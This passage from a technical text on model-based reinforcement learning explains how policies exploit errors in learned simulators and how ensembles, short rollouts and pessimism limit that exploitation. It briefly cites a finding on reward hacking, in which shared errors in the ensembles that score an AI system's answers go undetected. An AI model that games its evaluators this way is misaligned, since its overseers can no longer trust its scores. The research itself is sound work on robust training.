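Training only corrects a network's errors on recorded transitions, so all the members make nearly the same predictions close to those transitions. Further away, the data no longer determine the prediction, which depends on the network's initial random weights, the order of its training data and the general tendencies of networks of that type. The initial weights and data order differ between members, so their predictions tend to diverge.

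*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with networks fitted to 2,000 noisy points sampled from a sine wave, leaving a wide gap in the middle. The networks agreed near the data and tended to differ far from it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to measure the disagreement. If M members predict next states f₁ to f_M, their average is μ and their disagreement is

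u = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m − μ‖².

If four members predict that a joint will move to 10 degrees and a fifth predicts 20, then the mean μ is 12 and the variance u is 16. An agent can use u by avoiding or exploring places where it is high. It can also benefit from the ensemble without calculating u, by practising in every member.

### Switching members at every step

Kurutach and colleagues took the second approach after a policy trained in a single network got worse at the real Swimmer task while its imagined return rose. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, changes the training loop as follows:

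1. Run the policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for a humanoid body) and add the results to the dataset.
2. Train K networks on the dataset. They have the same design and differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they receive the data.
3. Run the policy in imagination. At every step, choose a member at random and take its prediction as the next state. Update the policy on these rollouts.
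4. After every five updates, calculate the policy's imagined return in each member separately. Continue as long as it has risen in more than 70 per cent of them. Otherwise, allow a few more updates in case the policy recovers, then go back to the real environment.

Random switching adds noise to the imagined rollout, as the higher temperature did in Doom. But the temperature made every prediction more random, whereas switching adds noise mainly where the members disagree, which is where the data are thin.

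Kurutach and colleagues compared this with other ways of producing the next state from a five-model ensemble. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and on half-cheetah the policy's performance fell in later rounds. This is probably because an average of five simulators is itself a single simulator. Its errors may be smaller, but they are the same each time the policy reaches a given state, so the search can still find and exploit them.

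Keeping one randomly chosen member for a whole episode also allowed overfitting. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and sensible behaviour earns 15 in each. An exploit earns 100 if one particular member makes three predictions in a row, and nothing otherwise. If a single member runs each episode, the exploit works in a fifth of episodes and earns 20 on average, so the search selects it. If the member changes at random at every step, the exploit works once in 125 attempts and earns 0.8 on average.

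The researchers also compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks with a single network. The policies kept improving as the number grew, most noticeably on half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which both need more complex simulators. This comparison measures real performance, so it doesn't show how much the policies still exploited the larger ensembles.

Part of the benefit may come from the stopping rule. Suppose an update is worthless and each member independently has an even chance of showing a gain. With five members, training continues only if at least four show a gain, which happens 19 per cent of the time. With 20 members, at least 15 must show a gain, which happens 2 per cent of the time. The real check is weaker because the members' errors are not independent and the policy has been trained in the same members that evaluate it.

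Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping according to the policy's true return did not give the best results. The rule was too cautious and left little room for exploration, so the simulators ended up poorly trained. This fits the earlier finding that acting on an optimistic error produces the data that correct it. A rule that prevented all exploitation of errors during training would also prevent some of those corrections.

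### Members that predict a range of outcomes

Chua and colleagues combined an ensemble with planning in a method called PETS. Each of the ensemble's five models predicts a bell curve for the next state, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single value. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what happened, so a model that is often wrong in some region does better by predicting a wide curve there.

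The members also train on different samples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. If the dataset has N transitions, each member gets N random draws from it, with repeats allowed, and so misses about 37 per cent of the transitions on average. An event that occurs once in the recordings therefore influences only some of the members, which makes them more likely to disagree about it.

To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS starts with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It assigns an ensemble member to each particle and draws each next state at random from the bell curve that member predicts. In one version, a particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout, and in another it gets a new one at every step. The planner averages the reward over the particles, improves the action sequence with the cross-entropy method and replans at every real step.

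This design separates two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' variances.

The variance of the members' means reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and the average of their variances reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. Suppose all five members of an ensemble predict a mean position of 10 with a variance of 4. The total variance is 4, all of it aleatoric. If they instead predict means of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a variance of 2, the total is still 4, but half of it is epistemic. An agent looking for useful data should explore the second case, since more data may not make the first any more predictable.

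On half-cheetah, PETS needed about an eighth of the data used by Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method without a simulator. Chua and colleagues also removed one part of the design at a time. Except on cartpole, the probabilistic ensemble did best, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of ordinary networks and a single ordinary network.

This ranking counts against the view that disagreement is the main protection, because having one network predict a variance helped more than adding four ordinary networks. The benefit can't have come from modeling real randomness, since the simulated bodies in these tasks move deterministically. The predicted variance may have helped by blurring outcomes that the network predicted poorly. Particles spread out over a long rollout, so distant rewards depend less on the choice of action, and the planner in effect ignores outcomes the network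 can't predict. Consistent with this, PETS still performed well when the researchers set the planning horizon too long, while planners without this randomness did poorly.

In PETS, the choice of simulator mattered more than how the particles moved through the ensemble. PETS did fairly well even when it followed the average prediction, although averaging had failed in ME-TRPO. This may be because PETS replans from the real state at every step, so its search has less opportunity to refine an exploit than a policy does over many updates in a fixed simulator.

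The evidence from PETS is incomplete because the main learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, which hides any later decline. PETS also doesn't penalize plans on which its five models disagree. If one model overestimates a plan's reward by 50, the average rises by 10, which may be enough to make the planner choose that plan.

The variance a network predicts is also an unreliable warning far from the training data, because nothing in training determines it there. Chua and colleagues sometimes saw it collapse to zero or grow enormously, so they had to keep it within the range found in training. *IPD* (2026), which uses a probabilistic ensemble to plan from a fixed dataset, still lists collapsing and exploding variance as a source of unstable training.

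### A policy that adapts to each member

A single policy that has to work in every member may become overcautious. If some members predict a slippery floor and others a rough one, the policy may settle on a slow walk that is safe on both. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, instead train a policy that can adapt to any member with one small update. Their method, MB-MPO, treats each member as a separate task. If θ is the policy's weights and J_k(θ) its imagined return in member k, one update gives

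θ_k′ = θ + α∇J_k(θ),

where α is the size of the update. Training then adjusts θ to maximise the average of J_k(θ_k′) over all the members. If α is 0, the policy doesn't adapt, and the method is close to ME-TRPO.

The adapted policies also collect the real data. Each one tends to exploit its own member's errors, so it visits the places where that member is wrong, and the next round of training can correct those errors. Collecting data this way improved performance by 12 per cent on half-cheetah and 11 per cent on a two-legged walker, compared with using the unadapted policy. Using exploitation to find errors is reasonable only if the resulting failures are tolerable.

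MB-MPO learned faster than ME-TRPO and reached higher returns on the more complex tasks. On half-cheetah with episodes of 1,000 steps, MB-MPO improved steadily in all three runs. Without adaptation, learning proceeded properly in one run, stalled in another and undid good behaviour in the third.

Clavera and colleagues also deliberately added noise to each predicted state. In every round, they drew the noise's bias for each member at random between zero and a set maximum. ME-TRPO failed when the maximum was 0.5 or 1.0, but MB-MPO still learned to move forward. The bias was never negative, so part of it was common to all five members, which makes this a demanding test of tolerance for bad predictions. But the added error was the same everywhere, so the policy couldn't seek out places where it was larger, and the experiment doesn't directly test exploitation.

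### Errors that all members share

In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the best of 100 worthless plans looked worth about 2.5 when the errors had a standard deviation of 1. If the agent instead averages the estimates of five ensemble members with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the best plan looks worth about 1.1.

Members trained on the same data seldom have independent errors. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, the false gain with K members is about

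2.5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

| Correlation between errors | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an ensemble of five removes less than a tenth of the false gain, and adding more members makes almost no difference. Disagreement also becomes misleading, because the members' estimates differ with a standard deviation of only 0.45 while their average is typically wrong by about 0.92. An agent that used the disagreement as its margin of error would underestimate its typical error by about half. If the errors were independent, the agent would be too cautious, because the disagreement would be 1 and the typical error 0.45.

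In the extreme case of the maze with the imaginary passage, all five networks would probably predict the passage, because networks of the usual kind tend to generalise in the same way. That would make u close to zero exactly where the policy exploits the error, and adding a sixth network probably wouldn't help.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, also warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds the same problem in ensembles that score an AI system's answers, where an error shared by all members shifts the average without causing disagreement.

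Larger networks may make this worse. *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Kaur, 2025) cites research showing that ensemble members become more alike as networks grow, and that training them to disagree can make their predictions less accurate. Kaur proposes a method that pushes the members apart during training. On a standard image-recognition test, the main version scored 85.6 per cent and a version with a stronger push scored 83.8, compared with 85.9 for an ordinary ensemble. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't establish that the method reduces accuracy, but they show no gain either.

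### How well disagreement tracks error

Singh measured disagreement in RWM-U, a current version of the ANYmal robot simulator. RWM-U has five output networks, or heads, that each predict the next state. After 100 imagined steps, the disagreement between the heads had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, so predictions with more disagreement were usually less accurate.

The ensemble's disagreement greatly understated the error in its predictions. If the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation, about 68 per cent of the true outcomes would fall within it. Only 4.6 per cent did after 100 steps. To reach 68 per cent, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368, so a fixed multiplier can't correct it throughout a rollout. The simulator may have been trained on the same recordings used for this test, in which case the disagreement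 could be even less accurate on new data.

Singh identified two design choices that make the disagreement too small. First, the five members of the ensemble are heads on a shared network, and 89 per cent of each member's parameters are common to all five. Five fully separate networks were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps, but still far too confident. Second, the program averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all the members, which erases the differences that would otherwise build up. When each member continued from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within the range rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. But the disagreement was already too small after a single step, before separate rollouts or accumulated error could matter.

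Each head of RWM-U also predicts a variance, as the members of PETS do, but the training objective makes it useless. If a head predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the true value is y, the average training loss is

(μ − y)² + σ².

This objective is lowest when the predicted standard deviation, σ, is zero, however noisy the data are. In one-step predictions, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the typical error. The objective in PETS doesn't have this flaw, because it penalises a narrow distribution that misses the true value. Singh found that only one of 13 related public programs could have the flaw.

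Error and disagreement both grow along any rollout, so a high correlation between them can be misleading. A count of the steps would also correlate with error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier report on the same simulator, compared rollouts at the same step and still found a correlation of at least 0.58, so disagreement helps identify which rollouts are going wrong. However, disagreement's advantage over the step count was statistically clear at only one of four rollout lengths. In the later audit, the correlation was 0.42 with both the rollout and the number of steps held fixed.

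The recordings in these tests come from ordinary walking, whereas an optimiser will pursue any behaviour that gives high returns. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar behaviour on the half-cheetah task, using an ensemble of five simulators that predict future image features and share a fixed image-processing network. Disagreement among the simulators had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a further test, disagreement became less informative when either the starting situations or the actions were less familiar.

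This is a serious problem for any defence against exploitation, because the warning fails as the agent leaves the training data. It doesn't fail in every simulator. Across a wider mix of situations, disagreement correlated with error at 0.78 and 0.42 in two other families of simulators. Vakalis also combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the simulators used to develop it, but slightly worse in both other families.

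None of these correlations was measured on plans that an optimiser chose because they scored well across the whole ensemble. An ensemble probably protects less well against such plans, because an error in one model raises the average score less than an error that all the models share, so the search favours shared errors. Correlations measured on recorded or random behaviour therefore probably overstate the protection.

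### Could a smoother value function do the same job?

Ensembles take a lot of computation. ME-TRPO took about 10 hours on Swimmer and 110 on Ant with one graphics processor, and spent most of that time training the networks. Training the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, argue that much of the benefit of ensembles doesn't depend on having several simulators. They studied MBPO, which trains a value function, an estimate of future reward, on imagined transitions. On a humanoid task, an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks led to much better policies than one ordinary network, although the two simulators had similar average errors in predicting the next state. The main difference they found was that the ensemble produced a smoother value function.

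The Lipschitz constant L measures this smoothness as the most that the estimated value can change per unit of distance between two states. If the simulator misplaces the next state by a distance d, the resulting error in the value is at most L × d. With an L of 100, a misplacement of 0.1 can create a false gain of up to 10, but with an L of 10, the false gain is at most 1. An ensemble makes the value function smoother because its members predict slightly different next states for the same state and action. The agent learns from all of these predictions, so sharp peaks in the estimated value tend to average out.

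To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues used a single ordinary network and smoothed the value function directly. For each recorded state, they looked for the small change to the state that most altered its estimated value, then trained the value function to reduce that difference. On five simulated bodies, the resulting policies matched or outperformed those from the ensemble. On the humanoid, the method reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60 per cent of the real experience.

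| Method | Hours on Walker | Hours on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Probabilistic ensemble | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| One network with targeted smoothing | 45.4 | 48.3 |

Less targeted ways of smoothing the value function helped less. Limiting how sharply it could change anywhere gave little improvement over a single network on the three hardest tasks. Too low a limit also prevents the value function from representing real differences between states. Adding random changes, instead of searching for the most damaging ones, helped only slightly on Walker. This is only weak evidence that ensembles do more than add noise, because an ensemble's noise isn't equivalent to random changes. It is largest where the ensemble's predictions are uncertain.

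The experiments show that a designer can get an ensemble's performance without using one, at least in MBPO, which also limits exploitation by keeping imagined rollouts short. They don't prove that smoothing is the only reason ensembles work. Smoothing reduces how much a policy can gain from small prediction errors, but it offers little protection when the simulator puts the agent on the wrong side of a wall, because the value there may really be high. An ensemble can at least detect such an error if its members disagree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single network lacks these uncertainty estimates and would need a replacement for them.

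### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Several recent systems try to measure disagreement without training several full simulators. RWM-U uses several heads on a common network, while Henaff and colleagues repeated each prediction with dropout for their driving policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses either method, with five heads or ten dropout passes, to decide when to cut an imagined rollout short. It trains each head on its own sample of the data to make the heads' predictions more diverse, but an error in the shared network can still affect all of them.

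*EpicWorldModel* (2026) goes further and uses a single simulator, feeding it several samples of noise and treating the resulting predictions as an ensemble. This takes little compute, but the predictions all come from the same weights. Their spread resembles the variance within one member of PETS, so it may mostly reflect outcomes that the simulator has learned to treat as random. If the simulator wrongly gives a high probability to passing through a wall, every sample may pass through it.

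*WIMLE* (2026) uses several simulators, draws several random predictions from each, and gives uncertain imagined transitions less weight in training. The total variance can be split into the same two parts as in PETS, but the weighting uses the total. The agent therefore learns less from inherently random transitions, even if the simulator represents their randomness correctly.

Spieler and Behnke use one simulator of the dynamics but several value functions. Their planner, Dream-MPC, subtracts a penalty equal to a small constant times

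u = mean(q₁, …, q_M) × standard deviation(q₁, …, q_M),

where q₁ to q_M are the value functions' estimates. Multiplying by the mean adjusts the penalty to the scale of the rewards in each task.

The penalty had mixed benefits. With well-trained policies, removing it lowered the score from 596 to 583 on Acrobot Swingup and from 531 to 524 on a running humanoid, much less than the variation between runs. On a button-pressing task, removing it raised the success rate from 67 to 100 per cent, though with only three runs this may also be chance. The penalty mattered more when Spieler and Behnke used their planner during training. But when they added the penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planner that samples many action sequences, performance fell on all three groups of tasks.

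These value functions all evaluate the same predicted states, which limits the errors their disagreement can reveal. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the predicted endings of failed plans usually looked ordinary. Several value functions could agree on the value of such an ending without revealing that the agent can't reach it.

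## How much protection do short rollouts give?

Short rollouts stop small prediction errors from growing into large ones, and they keep the simulator close to states the agent has actually visited. MBPO, which uses short rollouts, learned quickly on standard tasks with little sign of exploitation. But an agent that simulates only a few steps still has to estimate the reward that comes later, and that estimate can spread a single simulator error across the whole task.

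### How small errors grow

Suppose a simulator predicts the angle of a pole. Each prediction adds a new error of d, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by a factor L. If all the new errors point the same way, the total after k steps is

d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

L is below 1 for a hanging pole with friction, which settles in the same position from slightly different starts. It is above 1 for a pole balanced upright, where a small tilt soon grows. The table gives the total error when d is 0.1 degrees.

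| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0.1° |
| 5 | 0.4° | 0.5° | 0.6° |
| 15 | 0.8° | 1.5° | 3.2° |
| 50 | 1.0° | 5.0° | 116° |

In the last column, the imagined pole ends up nowhere near the real one, although each prediction added only a tenth of a degree.

The table uses a constant d, but in a learned simulator d tends to grow, because a wrong prediction becomes an unfamiliar input for the next one. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2017) demonstrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets with bullseyes that move from side to side. The simulator predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't predict which way a bullseye will move when it is in the middle of its target. It can predict everything else perfectly.

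The agent can earn reward without hitting a bullseye, but this flaw still matters because one misplaced bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the game. The simulator wasn't trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes in the next one, and after a few steps the targets themselves tend to disappear. This makes the simulator almost useless for planning, even though no simulator of its type has a lower one-step error.

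### Branching from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO, short for model-based policy optimization. In ME-TRPO and MB-MPO, the ensemble methods described earlier, imagined rollouts begin where the task begins, so the simulator has to run for a long time to reach the later parts of a task. MBPO starts its rollouts from states the agent has already visited:

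1. Train an ensemble of probabilistic networks on all the real data. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and record the result.
3. Pick many recorded states at random. From each one, run the current policy for k steps in the simulator, choosing a member of the ensemble at random for every step. Store the imagined transitions.
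4. Update the policy and its value function on the imagined transitions, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that normally learns from real data alone. Then return to the second step, and retrain the ensemble from time to time.

Implementations often mix some real transitions into the last step. A common setting is 95 per cent imagined and 5 per cent real.

The length of a rollout no longer depends on the length of the task. If the agent has recorded states from throughout a 1,000-step run, even one-step rollouts can cover all of it. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates for every real step, so Janner and colleagues also ran SAC, which has no simulator, at a similar rate. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of MBPO's gain came from the imagined data.

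### How long should a rollout be?

Janner and colleagues derived a bound that helps explain the choice of k. It compares the real return of a new policy, J(π), with the return of a branched rollout, J_branch(π). In a branched rollout, the old policy acts in the real environment up to some moment, and the new policy then takes k steps in the simulator. Combining two of the original terms gives

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2r_max(γᵏh²ε_π + khε_m).

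Here r_max is the largest possible reward and h is again the effective horizon. The policy shift, ε_π, is the largest difference in any state between the new and old policies' action probabilities. The model error, ε_m, is the simulator's average error on the states the new policy visits.

The term with ε_π is the cost of starting from states that the old policy chose. It shrinks as k grows, because the new policy controls more of the rollout. The term with ε_m is the cost of trusting the simulator, and it grows with every step. Adding one more step to a rollout of length k reduces the first cost by γᵏhε_π and increases the second by hε_m, so a longer rollout improves the bound as long as

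γᵏε_π > ε_m.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy shift is 0.1. If the model error is 0.05, the best rollout length under the bound is 69 steps. If the error is 0.09, the best length is 11, and if it is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the simulator at all.

The bound describes this tradeoff but guarantees very little. If the largest reward is 1, no return in this example can exceed 100, yet the bound allows a gap of nearly 2,000 when the model error is 0.09 and rollouts are 11 steps long.

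A designer also doesn't know the simulator's error on states that the new policy has yet to visit. A version of the bound that uses only the error on the old policy's data has to add 2ε_π to that error as a safety margin. The assumed error is always larger than ε_π, so the best rollout length under this bound is zero.

To justify using the simulator, Janner and colleagues therefore trained simulators on one policy's data and measured their error as they kept improving the policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the simulator had more training data. The case for short rollouts thus depends on how well simulators generalised in these experiments, and no theorem guarantees that they will generalise as well elsewhere.

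A further experiment varied the rollout length on Hopper, a one-legged body. The best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step throughout retained much of the benefit. The simulator was accurate enough to run for 200 steps, but rollouts that long led to worse policies, and with 500 steps the agent couldn't learn effectively. The experiment measured only real performance, so it doesn't show whether long rollouts failed because the policy exploited the simulator's errors or only because those errors compounded.

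### Did the policies exploit the simulator?

To test for exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the learned simulator and the real task, and found that the two returns were highly correlated. In the other tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the simulator at all if the rollouts are short enough.

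That conclusion overstates what the experiment shows about short rollouts, because MBPO also switches between ensemble members at every step and keeps collecting real data, both of which work against exploitation. A comparison of imagined and real returns for policies trained on long rollouts would have helped to separate these effects, but Janner and colleagues don't report one. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since Eysenbach and colleagues saw signs of exploitation when they ran MBPO on the drawer-opening task mentioned earlier.

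### Why a single imagined step can be enough

An agent that imagines only k steps usually relies on a value function V for the later rewards and estimates the return as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ),

where sₖ is the last imagined state. This keeps the rollout short without ignoring the distant future. But any error in V counts almost in full, because its weight is γᵏ. When γ is 0.99, the weight is 0.97 after three steps and 0.86 after 15.

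In MBPO, the value function learns mostly from imagined transitions, so the simulator's errors can distort it even when every rollout is one step long and no error compounds. In the maze with the imaginary passage, the square beyond the wall is close to the goal, so its value is rightly high. One imagined step through the wall passes that value back to the square in front of it. Further one-step updates pass it back towards the start, until the agent expects the full return of 0.73 for a route that doesn't exist.

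Short rollouts therefore help by keeping simulated states within k steps of recorded ones, where predictions are usually better. They don't limit how far ahead the simulator's errors can matter. That depends on the effective horizon, which is what the safe horizon described earlier refers to, and it stays the same however short the rollouts are. The protection also fails if the simulator is wrong about an untried action in a familiar state, as in the maze, at least until the agent tries that action in reality.

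Value functions can also have errors of their own. Spieler and Behnke measured these errors in TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead and relies on value functions to estimate the rewards after that. On Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has 38 controls, its value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

Spieler and Behnke also studied BMPC, a related system whose policy learns to imitate the planner. Episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with a planner that samples many action sequences and −0.59 with their own planner, Dream-MPC. They suggest that replanning corrects some of the errors, which would explain the weaker correlations. Episodes that go badly may also take the dog into unfamiliar positions whose value is hard to estimate, so the correlations don't prove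 that value errors caused the low returns.

### What a short rollout cannot find

If every rollout stays within a few steps of recorded states, the agent can't use the simulator to discover a behaviour that needs a long series of unfamiliar moves. Suppose a robot has to climb over a box by taking 20 steps that it has never tried. A five-step rollout from the floor ends with the robot partway up. The value function hasn't been trained on that position, so the rollout can't show that the climb is worthwhile. The robot has to reach the later stages by chance in reality before it can practise them in the simulator.

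Spieler and Behnke trained a TD-MPC2 agent without planning, then used its value functions to evaluate episodes of Dog Run in which a much stronger policy was acting. The value functions gave nearly the same low estimate for every episode, including the best ones, apparently because the agent had never encountered such good behaviour. They would have given a planner looking three steps ahead little basis for choosing that behaviour.

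Very short planning can also be worse than not planning. On a cheetah-running task, a trained policy earned an average return of 751 by itself. The average was 591 with an earlier gradient-based planner that looked one step ahead, and 836 with Dream-MPC, which looked 15 steps ahead. Spieler and Behnke attribute the earlier planner's lower return to its short-sightedness. But that planner also refined a single plan with ten gradient steps, while Dream-MPC refined five plans with one step each.

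The same 15-step version of Dream-MPC had a small gap between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup. Spieler and Behnke credit this to the short horizon and replanning, but they didn't measure the gap for longer horizons or without replanning. They also measured it on only this one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. In Boney and colleagues' experiments, replanning made exploitation worse.

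### Giving distant rewards less weight

A designer can also shorten the effective horizon by planning with a lower discount factor than the task's. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can produce a better policy when the simulator is learned from limited data, even though the agent is then optimizing for the wrong discount factor.

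Lowering the discount factor, γ, can be understood as protection against overfitting. If γ is 0, the best action depends only on the immediate reward, so errors in the predicted dynamics can't affect the policy as long as the rewards are known. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one under some version of the dynamics, so errors in the data can lead to a bad choice in more ways. A lower γ leaves fewer candidates, which weakens the optimizer's curse. With more data, the simulator improves and the designer can safely raise γ.

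Lowering the discount factor γ makes the agent undervalue delayed rewards. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after ten steps. With a γ of 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81 and the agent waits for it. With a γ of 0.9, it is worth only 0.70 and the agent takes the smaller reward. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* isolates this effect by assuming an accurate simulator, and identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent can lose by using a shorter planning horizon.

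Lowering the discount factor γ shortens the effective horizon, which helps against errors whose apparent benefit comes late but makes a false shortcut relatively more attractive. In the maze, the false route takes four moves and the real one takes ten, so the false route looks about twice as good when γ is 0.9 and 64 times as good when γ is 0.5.

A single horizon for the whole task may also be too long in some states and needlessly short in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues choose the planning horizon separately for each state. Their agent learns to estimate how much error the simulator will accumulate from that state and plans fewer steps ahead where the estimate is high. It learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, including some that used no simulator.

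### Simulators that recover from their own errors

Another response to compounding error is to change how the simulator is trained. Ordinary training uses only real states as inputs, so the simulator never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Talvitie studied Hallucinated Replay, which runs the simulator and the environment side by side with the same actions. The simulator receives its own predicted state as input, even if that state is wrong, and learns to predict the environment's true next state. In the game Shooter, it can learn to draw a normal target even when its previous image contained a distorted one.

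Talvitie proved that this training objective is more closely tied to planning performance than ordinary one-step accuracy, under two conditions. The environment must be deterministic, and the policy used in the rollouts must choose its actions without looking at the state. If rewards lie between 0 and M, the average error in the predicted value of a T-step rollout is then at most

2M Σ γᵗ E[1 − P̂(s′ | z, a)],

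where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. The simulator's own state is z, the true next state is s′, and P̂ is the probability that the simulator gives to s′. The corresponding bound for ordinary one-step error is never smaller and can be much larger, because it assumes that the simulator never recovers from a wrong state.

The method can be misleading when the environment is random. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the simulator, and then stays as it landed. The method would train the simulator to predict that tails turns into heads, so it would penalise even a perfect simulator.

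In Shooter with moving bullseyes, Talvitie's planner used 15-step rollouts and learned to play well only with a simulator trained this way. When the bullseyes stood still, so that a perfect simulator was possible, ordinary training did better. When one simulator was used for every step of a rollout, performance collapsed once the training rollouts grew to 15 steps, because some corrections taught the simulator new errors, such as targets appearing from nowhere. Training a separate simulator for each step avoided this, and so did keeping the training rollouts short.

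These results are about compounding error more than exploitation. The disappearing targets made good plans look worthless, so no policy gained from their disappearance. The training rollouts also used random actions, which may never trigger the errors that a thorough search would find.

### When one-step rollouts fail

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) reimplemented MBPO with one-step rollouts and confirmed that it learned faster than SAC on six Gym tasks. They then tried 15 tasks from another standard collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar simulated bodies and the same physics engine. With identical settings, MBPO never did better than a random policy on six of the 15. SAC learned all six. Since MBPO differs from SAC only in using imagined data, those data must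 have caused the failures.

Compounding error can't explain the failures, because every rollout was one step long. On the six Gym tasks, the simulator's error on recorded data fell well below 25 per cent of the size of the correct answer. On the failing tasks it stayed above 25 per cent, and on two hopping tasks it stayed above 100 per cent. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the failing tasks, and none worked consistently.

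When they also replaced the learned simulator with the true physics, MBPO could learn where it had previously failed. But it still didn't learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks in this test. They concluded that the gap between the two collections was fundamental, but noted that DreamerV3 does very well on the DeepMind tasks, so the problem can't affect every method that learns from imagined rollouts.

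Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), found two more specific causes. One is that MBPO's networks predict the reward together with the change in every state variable. Because rewards in the DeepMind tasks lie between 0 and 1, they had too little influence on the training objective. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the networks predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were much higher. Since 95 per cent of the training data came from these networks, the value function learned to assign low values to almost every action.

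The second cause was that the networks predicted the change in state instead of the next state. On the same task, this made the networks much less certain and their imagined transitions less reliable. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected both faults by rescaling the state and reward targets separately and having the networks predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO outperform SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counts as failures, while still doing as well as before on Gym.

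In most of these failures, the simulator made good behaviour look worthless, which is the reverse of exploitation. The main exception was a pair of tasks with a four-legged body, where the value estimates were too high. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks let MBPO learn both tasks without any change to the simulator. This suggests that the problem on those tasks was at least partly in how the networks were learning, though it doesn't rule out exploitation.

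Measures against uncertain predictions didn't help either. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two variants of MBPO on the standing humanoid. One discards the more uncertain imagined transitions and lowers the reward on the rest, and the other rejects those whose uncertainty exceeds an adaptive threshold. Neither did better than a random policy until the researchers corrected the underlying networks. The two hopping tasks remained unsolved even then. Removing a ground-contact sensor let MBPO match SAC on one of them, probably because the sensor's readings jump and the networks can predict only a single bell curve for each reading.

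## What can be done when the agent cannot collect new data?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further access to the real environment. This suits hospitals, factories and car makers, which often have extensive records but can't let a half-trained policy experiment on patients or public roads. Most methods rely on pessimism, assuming that actions with little data behind them turn out badly. Pessimism improves results in many experiments. But some of the failures it prevents also occur when the simulator is perfect, so exploiting simulator errors can't be the cause of all of them.

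### Why optimism stops working

An offline agent can't correct an optimistic error by acting on it, as an online agent can. If its model of a maze shows a passage where there is a wall, retraining on the same data would only recreate the passage, and the agent would discover the wall after deployment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism offline only inflates the value of actions with little support in the data. Pessimism lowers the value of these actions instead, but it also rules out unfamiliar actions that would have worked.

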